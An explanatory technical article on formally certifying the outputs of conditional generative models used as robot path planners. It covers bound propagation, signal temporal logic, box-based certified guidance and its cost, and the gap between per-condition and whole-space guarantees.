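# Provable guarantees for the outputs of deep generative models across a conditioning space

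## What is being certified when a generative model is certified?

A deep generative model is a neural network that turns random noise into something new, such as an image, a molecule or a path for a robot. Many of these models are conditional, which means they take a second input, the condition, that specifies what to generate. The condition might be a text prompt or a robot's starting position. Certifying such a model means showing, by proof or by a statistical bound with a stated confidence, that its outputs meet a precisely written requirement.

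*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) gave proofs of this sort for generated robot paths. Each proof held at one condition, and extending them to the conditioning space, the set of all conditions the model may receive, was left to future work. The difficulty of that extension depends on what a proof at a single condition consists of.

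### The generator as a function

A generator G(z, y) takes a condition y and random noise z (the latent input) and produces an output x. In one task from Giacomarra and colleagues, an agent has to cross a U-shaped maze without touching the walls. Here y is the agent's starting position, x is the list of its positions over the next couple of dozen time steps, and z is a vector drawn from a standard normal distribution. Different draws of z give different paths from the same start. The path is fixed once z and y are both fixed, and everything that follows depends on this.

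A generative adversarial network (GAN) already has this form. During training, a generator network turns noise into candidate paths, a second network, the critic, scores how much they differ from real ones, and the generator adjusts to reduce the difference. After training, only the generator is used, and it maps z and y to x in a single pass. The designer can choose how many numbers z contains.

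Diffusion training adds Gaussian noise to real examples, step by step, until only noise remains, and a network e learns to estimate the noise in a corrupted example. Generation starts from pure noise x_T and removes a little at each of T steps. In the original version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), each step also adds fresh noise, so the same x_T can lead to many outputs. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) notes that no single latent space exists under this procedure.

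Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote the step in a more general form. With the condition added, it reads:

xₜ₋₁ = √(αₜ₋₁) · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · e(xₜ, t, y) + σₜ · wₜ

The term x̂₀ is the current estimate of the finished output, computed from xₜ and the network's noise estimate. The constant αₜ sets how much of the original signal remains at step t, wₜ is fresh noise, and σₜ sets the amount of that noise. One choice of σₜ gives DDPM. Setting σₜ = 0 removes the last term and makes each step deterministic. This gives the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), which uses the same trained network. The starting noise is then the only source of randomness, so it can serve as z, and G(z, y) is the T steps run in sequence. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) also states that the initial latent uniquely determines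 the final image.

One could in principle keep the injected noise and stack all of it into one long latent vector, but that vector would be roughly T times as long, and the computation needed for a proof rises steeply with the number of latent coordinates. Diffusion models are already at a disadvantage because their latent input must have as many coordinates as their output. Giacomarra and colleagues therefore chose DDIM and cut the number of steps to 6, where DDPMs commonly use 1,000. They report that the generated paths varied much less with randomness confined to the first step.

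### Specification and satisfaction probability

A specification is a precise requirement that an output either meets or fails. It may depend on the condition, as in "end within one metre of the goal named in y". The satisfaction probability s(y) is the probability, over the draw of z, that G(z, y) meets the specification at y. Since G is deterministic, s(y) is also the total probability of the region of latent space where z produces an acceptable path.

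The probability s(y) that a model's output satisfies a rule can change with the condition y, even when the model and the rule stay the same. For example, suppose the model outputs x = y + z, where z is a standard normal random variable, and the rule is x < 3. At y = 0 the rule holds when z < 3, so s(0) ≈ 0.9987. At y = 2 it holds only when z < 1, so s(2) ≈ 0.84.

The rule does not hold for every z at either condition, because a normal variable has no upper limit. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Verification of deep probabilistic models* that extreme latent values can make almost any model produce garbage, so requiring a property to hold for every latent value gives trivial or meaningless results. They instead required the output to satisfy the property with high probability over z. The alternative is to forbid some latent values, as certified guidance does.

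### How a generator breaks a rule that its data obeyed

A generative model trained only on collision-free paths can still produce paths that collide. In the U-shaped maze and in a second task with scattered obstacles, none of the training paths used by Giacomarra and colleagues hit anything. They then counted how many samples it took to collect 200 acceptable paths from the GAN. The ratio of 200 to that count was 0.08 in the maze (about 2,500 samples) and 0.11 among the obstacles. The ratio at a road crossing was 0.27, but this is weaker evidence of rule-breaking because the specification required a left turn, while the task also allowed vehicles to go straight or turn right.

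Part of the explanation is that the network is usually a continuous function and its latent space is connected. Suppose that, for one start and one goal, the model can produce paths that pass a pillar on the left and paths that pass it on the right. As z moves gradually from a latent that gives a left-hand path to one that gives a right-hand path, the output also changes gradually, so somewhere in between the path crosses the pillar. Training can make the latents that produce such collisions very improbable, but it cannot eliminate them.

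*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) measured an effect of this kind. A diffusion model was trained on 50,000 points from three narrow bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, then used to draw 100 million samples. Some landed between the curves, where the true distribution has almost no mass and there were no training points. A diffusion model generates samples by following a learned estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-probability density. The true score jumps sharply between clusters, but the network had learned a smoothed version. In a second experiment, every training image contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but the model sometimes drew the same shape twice in one image.

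More training data and more sampling steps each reduced the number of stray points in the bell-curve experiment. However, verification is computationally practical only when there are few sampling steps. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Integration Matters*, cite earlier work in which larger datasets alone did not eliminate violations. They add that a constraint is hard to learn from data because the examples are all valid and so contain no explicit information about the invalid region.

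Training also differs from use, because a diffusion network is trained on noised versions of valid examples but receives its own intermediate results during sampling. Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds of input at matching noise levels. Near the end of the process, when little noise was left, the noised training examples led to almost no constraint violation, while the states from sampling led to persistent violation. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) describes the same drift in tasks with discrete answers. The standard reverse step carries information forward from the current state, including any wrong choices already made.

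### Bounding a network's outputs

The proofs come from neural network verification, whose basic problem is to find a network's lowest and highest output over a box of inputs. Testing individual points cannot prove these bounds, because the box contains infinitely many points.

Complete methods compute the exact limits but require a lot of computation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that a closely related task, finding the smallest input change that flips a network's answer, is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (a ReLU outputs max(0, a) for input a). Reluplex, an early complete tool, could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. Incomplete methods compute a lower limit guaranteed to be at or below the exact one and an upper limit guaranteed to be at or above it. CROWN, the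 incomplete method Zhang and colleagues introduced, handled more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

A two-neuron generator is enough to show how this works. Hold y fixed, let z be a single number, and let

x = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)

be a vehicle's sideways distance, in metres, from the centre of its lane. The specification is x ≤ 1.5. (The function is just the absolute value of z, so the true answers are easy to check.) Let z range over the interval from −1 to 1.

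The simplest form of bound propagation carries an interval through each operation. The two neurons each lie in [0, 1], so the method bounds their sum by [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1] because one of the neurons is always 0, but the method does not track this dependence. Since 2 exceeds 1.5, the method fails to certify a requirement that holds.

CROWN keeps track of the dependence by replacing each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the neuron's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the line above runs from height 0 at l to height u at u, with slope u/(u − l). In the example that slope is 1/2, which gives

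ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) ≤ (1 − z)/2.

Adding the two inequalities cancels z and leaves x ≤ 1, so the specification holds on the whole interval. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid for the lower line. Slope 0 for both neurons gives x ≥ 0, which is exact. Slope 1 for the first and 0 for the second gives x ≥ z, and hence x ≥ −1, which is true but too loose to be useful. CROWN can choose these slopes separately for each neuron, and Zhang and colleagues attribute to this most of its improvement over the previous method, which was up to 26% in their tests.

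In a deep network, the procedure starts at the output and replaces ReLUs with lines, layer by layer, until the output has bounds that are linear in the input. The extremes of these bounds over a box are easy to compute. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated this for arbitrary computation graphs in a library called auto_LiRPA. This generality matters for generators because a diffusion sampler, for example, is not a plain stack of layers but applies one network several times, with arithmetic in between. Giacomarra and colleagues tried interval propagation on their planners, but the bounds were too loose to be useful, so they ran CROWN through auto_LiRPA instead.

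Tighter bounds let a proof cover more probability. The interval from −1 to 1 holds 68% of a standard normal distribution, so the proof above yields s(y) ≥ 0.68. Interval propagation gives the upper limit 2a on [−a, a], so it works only up to a = 0.75 and certifies s(y) ≥ 0.55. Linear bounds work up to a = 1.5 and certify s(y) ≥ 0.87, which is the true value in this example.

### Soundness and the verdict "unknown"

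Both methods are sound, meaning that they never certify something false. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) states this as a theorem for intervals, and Xu and colleagues prove it for linear bounds. But when an approximate method fails to certify a property, the property may or may not hold, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out. For example, if the output must not exceed 1.5 and the method computes an upper bound of 2, the true maximum could be 1.9, which breaks the requirement, or 1, which meets it. The correct verdict is then "unknown", and it can change to "violated" only if someone finds a concrete input that breaks the requirement.

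In the field's annual competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

Splitting the box into smaller pieces can resolve an "unknown". If the example is split at z = 0, one neuron is constantly 0 in each half, so even interval propagation proves x ≤ 1. Branch and bound automates the splitting, and the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines it with linear bounds whose slopes it optimises. With enough splits, the search is complete for ReLU networks. However, the number of pieces can double with every neuron that needs a split, and a tool that runs out of time also returns "unknown".

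A smaller caveat to every verdict is that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may no longer count as one if the computation is executed differently.

### Writing requirements on paths

A limit on lane position at one moment is easy to write down. Requirements on a whole path need a language with time in it, and signal temporal logic (STL) is the usual choice. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give its standard definition. The building block is a predicate, a numerical function of the state that must not fall below zero. Formulas combine predicates with "not" and "and", and with three operators over a stated time interval:

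- *always*: the requirement holds at every time in the interval;
- *eventually*: it holds at some time in the interval;
- *until*: one requirement holds up to a time, within the interval, at which a second one holds.

Each formula also has a robustness value. Its sign shows whether the path meets the formula, and its size is the margin. For a predicate, the robustness value is the value of the predicate's function. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of the two values. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

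Consider a robot that drives to a charging dock mounted on a wall. It should keep 0.3 metres clear of walls, and it should come within 1 metre of the dock. Four time steps give these numbers, in metres:

| Time step | Distance to nearest wall | Distance to dock | Clearance value (wall distance − 0.3) | Dock value (1 − dock distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
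| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

"Eventually near the dock" has robustness 0.8, the largest dock value. "Always clear of walls" has robustness −0.2, because the robot comes too close at the last step. Their conjunction has the smaller of the two values, −0.2, so the path fails.

That is probably the wrong requirement for a dock on a wall. "Clear of walls until near the dock" fits better. For each possible arrival step, the score is the smaller of the dock value at that step and the lowest clearance value so far. The scores are −4.0, −2.0, 0.2 and −0.2. The formula's value is the highest of these, 0.2, so the path meets it with 20 centimetres to spare. Changing one operator changes whether the same path passes, so a proof is useful only if the formula expresses the right requirement.

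Bound propagation can handle minimum and maximum because they can be written with ReLUs, for example min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). A formula can therefore be added to the generator as a few extra layers. If a verifier shows that the robustness value stays above zero over a whole box of latents, every path generated from that box satisfies the formula. Giacomarra and colleagues added the yes-or-no version of the formula in this way, and used the robustness value to search for promising latents.

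### Proof, success rate and realism

One of their results shows how a certificate differs from a good score. Besides the certified GAN, they tested ordinary guidance, which adjusts each latent by gradient steps to raise the robustness value and proves nothing. In the maze both methods scored 1.00, with 200 acceptable paths from 200 samples. The certified GAN's score followed from the proof, but the score for ordinary guidance was only an observation, and a model that fails 1% of the time would still produce 200 acceptable paths in a row about 13% of the time. At the road crossing, ordinary guidance fell to 0.72 while the certified GAN stayed at 1.00. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that sampling can estimate a probability, but that an estimate is not a rigorous guarantee. Turning an estimate into a guarantee requires a stated confidence and a stated assumption about where the samples came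 from.

Satisfying a constraint does not make an output realistic. A generator that left the robot standing at its starting point would satisfy "always avoid the wall" with probability 1, but it would be useless as a planner. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) therefore scores the share of valid samples and the fit to the data distribution separately. In its toy experiment, a method that projects every noisy intermediate state onto the permitted set guaranteed validity but often produced samples unlike the data. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with simulated bouncing balls, where corrections during sampling prevented collisions by making the balls jitter and turn sharply in ways real balls do not.

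## How is a model certified at one fixed condition?

Certified guidance changes the noise that goes into the trained network and leaves the network itself unchanged. For a fixed condition y, Giacomarra and colleagues look for a new distribution over latent inputs to replace the standard normal. Under this distribution, G(z, y) must satisfy the STL formula with probability 1. The distribution must also preserve relative likelihoods among the latents that can still occur, so one that was three times as likely as another stays three times as likely. This requirement is meant to keep the modified model similar to the original, and through it to the training data.

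The natural solution is to discard some latents and rescale the rest. Let A be the set of all latents whose path satisfies the formula at y, so that s(y) is its probability under the original distribution. Computing A is generally infeasible for a neural network, but any smaller set B inside A will do. The new density is

p_B(z) = p(z) / p(B) for z in B, and 0 elsewhere,

where p is the original density and p(B) is the original probability of landing in B. Dividing by a constant leaves all ratios unchanged, and no latent outside A can occur. The remaining task is to find a set B that provably lies inside A. Giacomarra and colleagues build it from boxes, in which each latent coordinate has its own lower and upper limit.

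### Boxes of weights in Bayesian neural networks

The boxes come from research on Bayesian neural networks, a different kind of random network. Their weights are random variables with a distribution learned from data, so each draw of the weights gives a different ordinary network. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) studied the probability that a randomly drawn network gives a safe output for every input in a set T.

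They drew a weight vector, put a box of fixed size around it, and used interval or linear bounds to check that every network in the box was safe on all of T. After many draws, they merged overlapping safe boxes and added up the probabilities. The total is a proven lower bound on the safety probability because the boxes contain only safe networks. In one test, a network that advises aircraft to climb or descend had to recommend a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute throughout certain regions of its input space. With 10,500 draws, interval bounds gave a lower bound of 0.974 in 136 seconds, and linear bounds gave 0.980 in 723 seconds.

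A fixed box size is a weakness of this method. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) points out that some inputs allow only small boxes, and that with many weights a small box holds a minuscule share of the probability. The paper's method grows each box after it passes the check, until the proof fails. A refined version grows the box further in directions where the network's gradient indicates that the output will stay safe. The paper's bounds on image benchmarks were up to 40% tighter than the previous best. Certified guidance, which Hosseini co-authored, applies the growing boxes to latent inputs instead of weights.

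### Finding and growing the boxes

For one condition y, the procedure of Giacomarra and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Draw a random latent and move it by gradient ascent on the STL robustness value, so that its path satisfies the formula by as wide a margin as possible. The resulting latent is the pivot.
2. Place a box around the pivot that extends 0.01 in each direction along every coordinate (its half-width).
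3. Run the verifier on a function that equals 1 if the path satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The box passes if the verifier's lower bound over the whole box is 1.
4. If the box passes and does not overlap an earlier box, increase the half-width by 0.005 and verify again.
5. When an enlarged box fails, keep the last one that passed and start again from a new random latent.

They repeated this up to 20 times for a GAN and 5 times for a diffusion model. (Read literally, their pseudocode tests the enlarged box that has just failed, and so would never keep anything. The accompanying text makes clear that the largest certified box is the one to keep.)

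In the lane example from the previous section, the robustness value 1.5 − |z| is highest at z = 0, so the pivot is 0. The box then grows outwards from 0 until the computed bound exceeds the limit.

The gradient search is needed because random latents make poor pivots. Most of the maze GAN's samples violated the formula, so most boxes around random latents would fail immediately. Giacomarra and colleagues also tried letting boxes grow faster along the gradient, as Batten and colleagues had done with weights. This found acceptable regions less effectively than growing the boxes equally in every direction, and they suspect the gradient made the boxes expand too abruptly.

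### Sampling from the boxes

Since the coordinates of z are independent standard normal variables, the probability of a box is a simple product. If box Bᵢ has limits lᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ in coordinate j, then

p(Bᵢ) = ∏ⱼ (Φ(uᵢⱼ) − Φ(lᵢⱼ)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The boxes do not overlap, so p(B) is the sum of these probabilities. To generate a path, the sampler picks box i with probability p(Bᵢ)/p(B) and then draws each coordinate from a normal distribution truncated to the box's limits. The result is a mixture of truncated normals.

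For example, suppose z is a single number and the two certified boxes are [0.5, 1] and [−2, −1.5]. Their probabilities are 0.150 and 0.044, so the sampler should choose [0.5, 1] about 77% of the time. Choosing each box half the time would make latents in [−2, −1.5] too common and violate the requirement on relative likelihoods. Overlapping boxes would cause a similar error, because latents in the overlap would be counted twice.

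This sampler never discards a draw. One could instead draw from the original distribution until a latent lands in B, but that would be very slow if B has low probability.

### Why the probability is exactly 1

The new sampler draws latents only from the boxes. A sound verifier has shown that the satisfaction function is at least 1 throughout each box. The function takes only the values 0 and 1, so it equals 1 everywhere in the box, and every path generated from a latent in the box satisfies the formula. This argument involves no sampling error and requires no assumptions about the training data.

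The guarantee also does not depend on how well the gradient search works. A poor search or loose bounds can only make the boxes smaller or fewer. If no box passes, B is empty and the method provides no certified model for that y.

The guarantee covers only the modified model, and the original sampler breaks the rule as often as before. However, because B lies inside A, p(B) is a certified lower bound on s(y), the original model's satisfaction probability. Wicker and colleagues used their boxes to compute this kind of bound.

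### Results on four planning tasks

Giacomarra and colleagues trained their models on paths from a conventional planning algorithm and tested them on four tasks. Three are the maze, road crossing and obstacle tasks from the previous section. The vehicle at the crossing has to turn left and stay on the road, and the agent in the obstacle task has to reach a goal. In the fourth task, a drone has to avoid buildings in a three-dimensional city for 30 time steps.

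The table gives the same score as before (200 divided by the number of samples needed) for all four tasks and both kinds of model.

| Model and method | Maze | Crossing | Obstacles | City (3D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, original | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| GAN, ordinary guidance | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GAN, certified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diffusion, original | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.09 | not run |
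| Diffusion, ordinary guidance | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.56 | not run |
| Diffusion, certified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |

The certified scores follow from the proofs, so those rows are mainly a check on the code. Ordinary guidance was least reliable with the diffusion model in the obstacle task, where it failed in almost half the attempts.

The GAN and diffusion rows are not directly comparable. The diffusion models generated shorter paths in the maze (17 time steps instead of 24) and at the crossing (16 instead of 23). Giacomarra and colleagues also loosened the formulas for the diffusion models because the gradient search did not reach positive robustness values otherwise.

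### What the proofs cost

One round of verification took about 2 minutes for a GAN and about 120 minutes for a diffusion model, even with only six diffusion steps. Giacomarra and colleagues attribute the gap to the diffusion model's more complicated structure and larger latent space. They report that verification time for diffusion models grows exponentially with model complexity and the number of latent coordinates.

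This growth ruled out diffusion for the city task. A path of 30 points in three dimensions needs 90 latent numbers, and the diffusion model also needed more than six steps to generate well. The certified GAN handled the task because its designers could choose a smaller latent space. Boxes can be computed in parallel and checked for overlaps at the end, but this does not shorten any single verification.

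Once the boxes exist, generation is fast. The certified GAN took about half a second to produce 200 acceptable paths. Ordinary guidance took about 20 minutes, because it solves a new optimisation problem for every path. But drawing from the original GAN until 200 paths passed took only 3 seconds. For diffusion, the certified model took 2 seconds, guidance took 60 minutes, and drawing from the original model took 15 seconds.

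These timings weaken the practical case for certification in these tasks. A planner that checks each path against the formula and discards the failures also releases only acceptable paths. The certified GAN takes about 2.5 seconds less per 200 paths than this planner, so it recovers the time spent on a single 2-minute verification only after about 9,600 paths from the same starting position. For diffusion the figure is about 110,000 paths, and growing one box takes many verifications. However, the certified model never needs more than one draw per plan, which matters more where acceptable paths are rare or a late plan is dangerous.

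### How much of the original model the boxes keep

The algorithm computes p(B), but Giacomarra and colleagues do not report its value for any task. That value cannot exceed s(y), which was roughly 0.08 for the GAN in the maze, and is probably far smaller.

The reason is the number of coordinates in the GAN's latent vector. Its size was matched to the length of the path, which suggests about 24 coordinates for the maze. In 24 dimensions, a box of half-width 0.5 centred at the origin holds about one ten-billionth of the probability of a standard normal distribution. At half-width 1 it holds about one ten-thousandth, and at half-width 2 about a third. A box of the same size centred anywhere else holds less, so twenty boxes together hold at most 20 times as much as one at the origin.

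Growing a box from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.005 takes 198 enlargements. If each needs one verification of the reported length, one GAN box would take more than six hours and one diffusion box more than two weeks. This is only indirect evidence, because the final box sizes are not reported, but it suggests that the certified models used a tiny part of their latent space. The algorithm also computes the box probabilities on a logarithmic scale for numerical stability, as one would with very small numbers.

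The aircraft network of Wicker and colleagues had far more random quantities, but its boxes still held about 97% of the probability. This is probably because the weights of a trained Bayesian network vary little, so its output hardly changes from draw to draw, whereas a generator's latent inputs are meant to change its output.

A small p(B) does not affect the proof but may affect the variety of the paths. Neighbouring latents give similar paths, so much of the variety has to come from using different boxes, and the rule for choosing boxes makes this difficult in high dimensions. If two small boxes have equally likely pivots but one is 20% wider in every dimension, then in 24 dimensions the wider box has 1.2²⁴ ≈ 79 times the volume, so the sampler chooses it about 79 times as often. A model with 20 certified boxes could therefore draw almost all its paths from one or two of them.

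The requirement to preserve relative likelihoods does not prevent this, because it applies only to latents that are still allowed. A tiny box around one good pivot would satisfy it. A model restricted to that box would be certified with probability 1 and would produce nearly the same path every time.

Giacomarra and colleagues compare realism by measuring how likely the chosen latents are under the original distribution. They report the total log-density of 200 samples, which gives the per-sample averages below. Higher values (closer to zero) mean more likely latents.

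| Model and task | Original model, acceptable paths only | Ordinary guidance | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, maze | −33.6 | −44.8 | −35.3 |
| GAN, crossing | −44.5 | −47.2 | −41.5 |
| GAN, obstacles | −20.2 | −21.2 | −18.7 |
| GAN, city | −42.5 | −70.8 | −47.3 |
| Diffusion, maze | −44.3 | −44.5 | −49.1 |
| Diffusion, crossing | −42.3 | −42.3 | −43.5 |
| Diffusion, obstacles | −39.4 | −38.4 | −42.6 |

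They conclude that certified paths are at least as likely as those from ordinary guidance. The GAN results support this, most clearly in the city, where the gradient search moved far into improbable latents. But in the diffusion results, the certified samples were less likely than the guided ones in all three tasks.

Log-density is also a poor measure of variety. For 24 standard normal numbers, a typical draw has a log-density of about −34, while the origin has about −22. A model that always used the origin would beat every maze score in the table but generate only one path.

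Giacomarra and colleagues judge variety visually, from plots of the generated paths. They find the variability of the certified GAN good overall. They are more critical of the diffusion model, where the gradient search kept ending in the same regions and acceptable boxes were harder to find. A more direct test would be to count how many of the original model's distinct routes survive, such as those passing on either side of each obstacle.

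Shapes other than boxes might keep more of the model's input space. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) uses linear bounds to construct a polytope, a region with flat sides at any angle, in which every input provably meets the requirement. The method adjusts the bounds to increase the polytope's volume and splits the input region to approximate it more accurately. *PREMAP* (2024) extends this approach and adds a sound test of whether at least a chosen proportion of an input region meets a property. A similar proportion for certified guidance would show how much of the model remains. However, polytopes would make sampling harder, because the probability of a slanted region under a normal distribution is not a simple product of the probabilities for each dimension.

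### The proof holds for one value of y

Every step of certified guidance uses the chosen condition y. The gradient search maximises robustness at y, and the verifier keeps y constant while the latent z varies over the box. If the robot starts somewhere else, the same latents produce different paths, and the existing proofs do not cover those paths. A new start requires a new search and new proofs, and each verification takes 2 or 120 minutes.

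For some uses, certifying one condition is enough. Giacomarra and colleagues describe the obstacle task as having a fixed start and destination, so a certificate for that start may be enough. A robot that replans from its current position would need many certificates. In future work, the researchers aim to "reduce the dependence on specific values in the conditioning space" and develop guarantees that hold across the whole space.

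No published version of certified guidance seems to certify a whole set of conditions at once yet. Part of the idea appeared earlier in work on Bayesian neural networks, where Wicker and colleagues passed a box of weights and a set of inputs through the network together, so each of their boxes was safe for every input in the set. Certified guidance keeps the box of random quantities but reduces the set of inputs to a single point.

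A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, uses an image generator that takes a distance and four noise values and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance when both the distance and the noise vary within small ranges. The specification concerns a single image and depends on the second network's estimate, so the problem is much simpler than certifying a path from any starting position.

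Other researchers intervene during generation instead of using precomputed boxes. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) describes several planners that do this, including SafeDiffuser and SafeFlow, which build barrier functions into the sampling process to keep the generated path within a safe set. These corrections happen after the condition is known.

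## Why does certifying conditions one at a time not cover them all?

Proving that the planner is safe from one starting position does not establish that it is safe from every starting position, in any of the three senses below. The claim could mean that the planner is safe on average over starts, that its probability of being safe is at least some minimum from each start, or that a single draw of noise is safe from all of them.

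### Four guarantees

Let Y be a set of conditions and ε a small failure probability. As before, s(y) is the probability, over the draw of z, that G(z, y) meets the specification at y.

- *Per-condition*: s(y₀) ≥ 1 − ε at one chosen condition y₀.
- *Average*: the mean of s(y) is at least 1 − ε when y comes from a stated distribution on Y.
- *Worst-condition*: for every y in Y, P(G(z, y) meets the specification) ≥ 1 − ε.
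- *Simultaneous*: P(for every y in Y, G(z, y) meets the specification) ≥ 1 − ε.

The worst-condition and simultaneous guarantees differ only in the position of "for every y". In the worst-condition guarantee it is outside the probability, so each condition may fail on its own small set of latents. In the simultaneous guarantee it is inside, so a latent counts as a success only if it works at every condition in Y.

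Dvijotham and colleagues posed their verification problem in the worst-condition form. Wicker and colleagues' safety probability has the simultaneous form, with a network's random weights in place of z. The distinction also matters in engineering. *Modeling, Control and Numerics of Gas Networks* (2020) considers pipelines with random customer demand, where the pressure must stay within bounds throughout a time interval with probability p. Meeting the bounds with probability p at each separate moment is easier, because different demand patterns can then break them at different moments.

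A one-line generator shows how far apart the four numbers can be. Let

x = y + 0.5z,

where z is a standard normal number, and require x to lie in [−1, 1]. One can think of y as a vehicle's sideways position in its lane and x as its position a moment later. The acceptable latents at condition y are those from −2 − 2y to 2 − 2y. At y = 0 this is the interval [−2, 2], which has probability 0.954. At y = 1 it is [−4, 0], with probability 0.50. The interval always has length 4, but it slides away from the likely values of z as y grows.

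| Probability of meeting the requirement | y from 0 to 1 | y from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| At the single condition y = 0 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Average, y uniform on the range | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Worst condition | 0.50 (at y = 1) | 0.00003 (at y = 3) |
| Simultaneous | 0.48 | 0 |

For conditions from 0 to 1, only latents in [−2, 0] work at every one, which gives the value 0.48.

### Which guarantees imply which

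A simultaneous guarantee implies a worst-condition guarantee at the same level. Any latent that works at every condition also works at each y, so the simultaneous probability cannot exceed s(y) for any y. Wicker and colleagues state this inequality for Bayesian networks. A worst-condition guarantee implies a per-condition guarantee at each member of Y. It also implies an average guarantee for every distribution on Y, because a mean cannot be lower than the smallest value.

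The reverse implications do not hold. In the example, the average is 0.80 even though one condition is at 0.50. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives a similar example for models that output a set of possible answers, where the set contains the right answer 99% of the time on easy inputs and 50% on hard ones. If nine inputs in ten are easy, the average is 94%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a systematic version, in which too many failures in one group of inputs offset too few in another. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that many applications need a prediction to be valid for a given individual, not merely on average.

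Per-condition and average guarantees do not imply each other in general. The value 0.954 at y = 0 does not constrain the average over other conditions. An average over a continuous range does not bound the value at any single y, because a single point has probability zero. With finitely many conditions, an average does limit how low each value can be. If ten equally likely conditions average 0.99, none can be below 0.90, because even with the other nine at 1, the tenth must be at 0.90 to give that average.

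Boole's inequality offers a partial route from worst-condition to simultaneous guarantees. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes how it links separate probability requirements to a joint one. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. For the two conditions y = 0 and y = 1, the probability of no failure under either is therefore at least 1 − 0.046 − 0.50 ≈ 0.45, close to the true 0.48.

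The bound weakens quickly as conditions are added. For 100 conditions that each succeed with probability 0.99, the lower bound on the probability that all of them succeed is 0. The true probability can also be 0, because if each of 100 starting positions fails on a separate 1% of latents, every latent fails for one of them. *Joint dynamic probabilistic constraints with projected linear decision rules* (2016) notes that the probability level chosen for individual constraints can be far from the level that holds jointly.

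A planner that draws a new z for each request needs only a worst-condition guarantee. The simultaneous guarantee matters when one draw is reused for many conditions, as in a Bayesian network whose weights are sampled once and then used on every input, or a generator that always runs from the same stored random seed.

Some methods prove the simultaneous guarantee even when the goal is the weaker one. For each latent in a box, the method of Dvijotham and colleagues computes an upper limit on the violation that holds for all conditions in the set at once, then bounds the probability that this limit is positive. A latent with a negative limit works at every condition, so the guarantee is simultaneous. In the example, such a method could certify at most 0.48 on the range from 0 to 1 and nothing on the range from 0 to 3.

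The loss is small on narrow ranges. For y between 0.98 and 1, the worst-condition and simultaneous probabilities are both 0.50. Dvijotham and colleagues used intervals of this width, 0.02, in their experiment with a model that predicts an unknown function's value at a chosen point.

### When no single latent set works

Suppose certified guidance finds the largest possible box at y = 0, which is [−2, 2]. A sampler restricted to this box meets the requirement every time at y = 0. At y = 1, the same sampler succeeds only when z ≤ 0, which is half the time. The original model also succeeds half the time at y = 1, so the certificate from y = 0 brings no benefit at y = 1.

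The smaller box [−2, 0] works for every condition from 0 to 1, but it reduces the variety of outputs. At y = 0, the restricted sampler never draws a positive z, so it never moves the vehicle to the positive side of the lane, although half of the acceptable outputs lie there.

Widening the range of conditions shrinks the shared box further. The latents acceptable for every condition from 0 to Y₁ form the interval [−2, 2 − 2Y₁], which contains only the point −2 when Y₁ = 2 and is empty when Y₁ is larger. Yet each condition still has acceptable latents of its own. At y = 2.5, they form the interval [−7, −3], which has probability 0.0013 under the original distribution. A sampler restricted to that interval would meet the requirement at y = 2.5 with probability 1.

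No single latent is acceptable for all 100 starting positions above, even though each position succeeds with probability 0.99. Low probabilities at the far end of the range are therefore not the underlying cause.

A certificate for a wide range of conditions therefore has to map each condition y to a latent set B(y) such that G(z, y) meets the specification for every z in B(y). In the example, B(y) = [−2 − 2y, 2 − 2y] works for all y. A sampler that draws z from B(y) meets the specification with probability 1 at every condition, even over ranges where the original model's simultaneous probability is 0.

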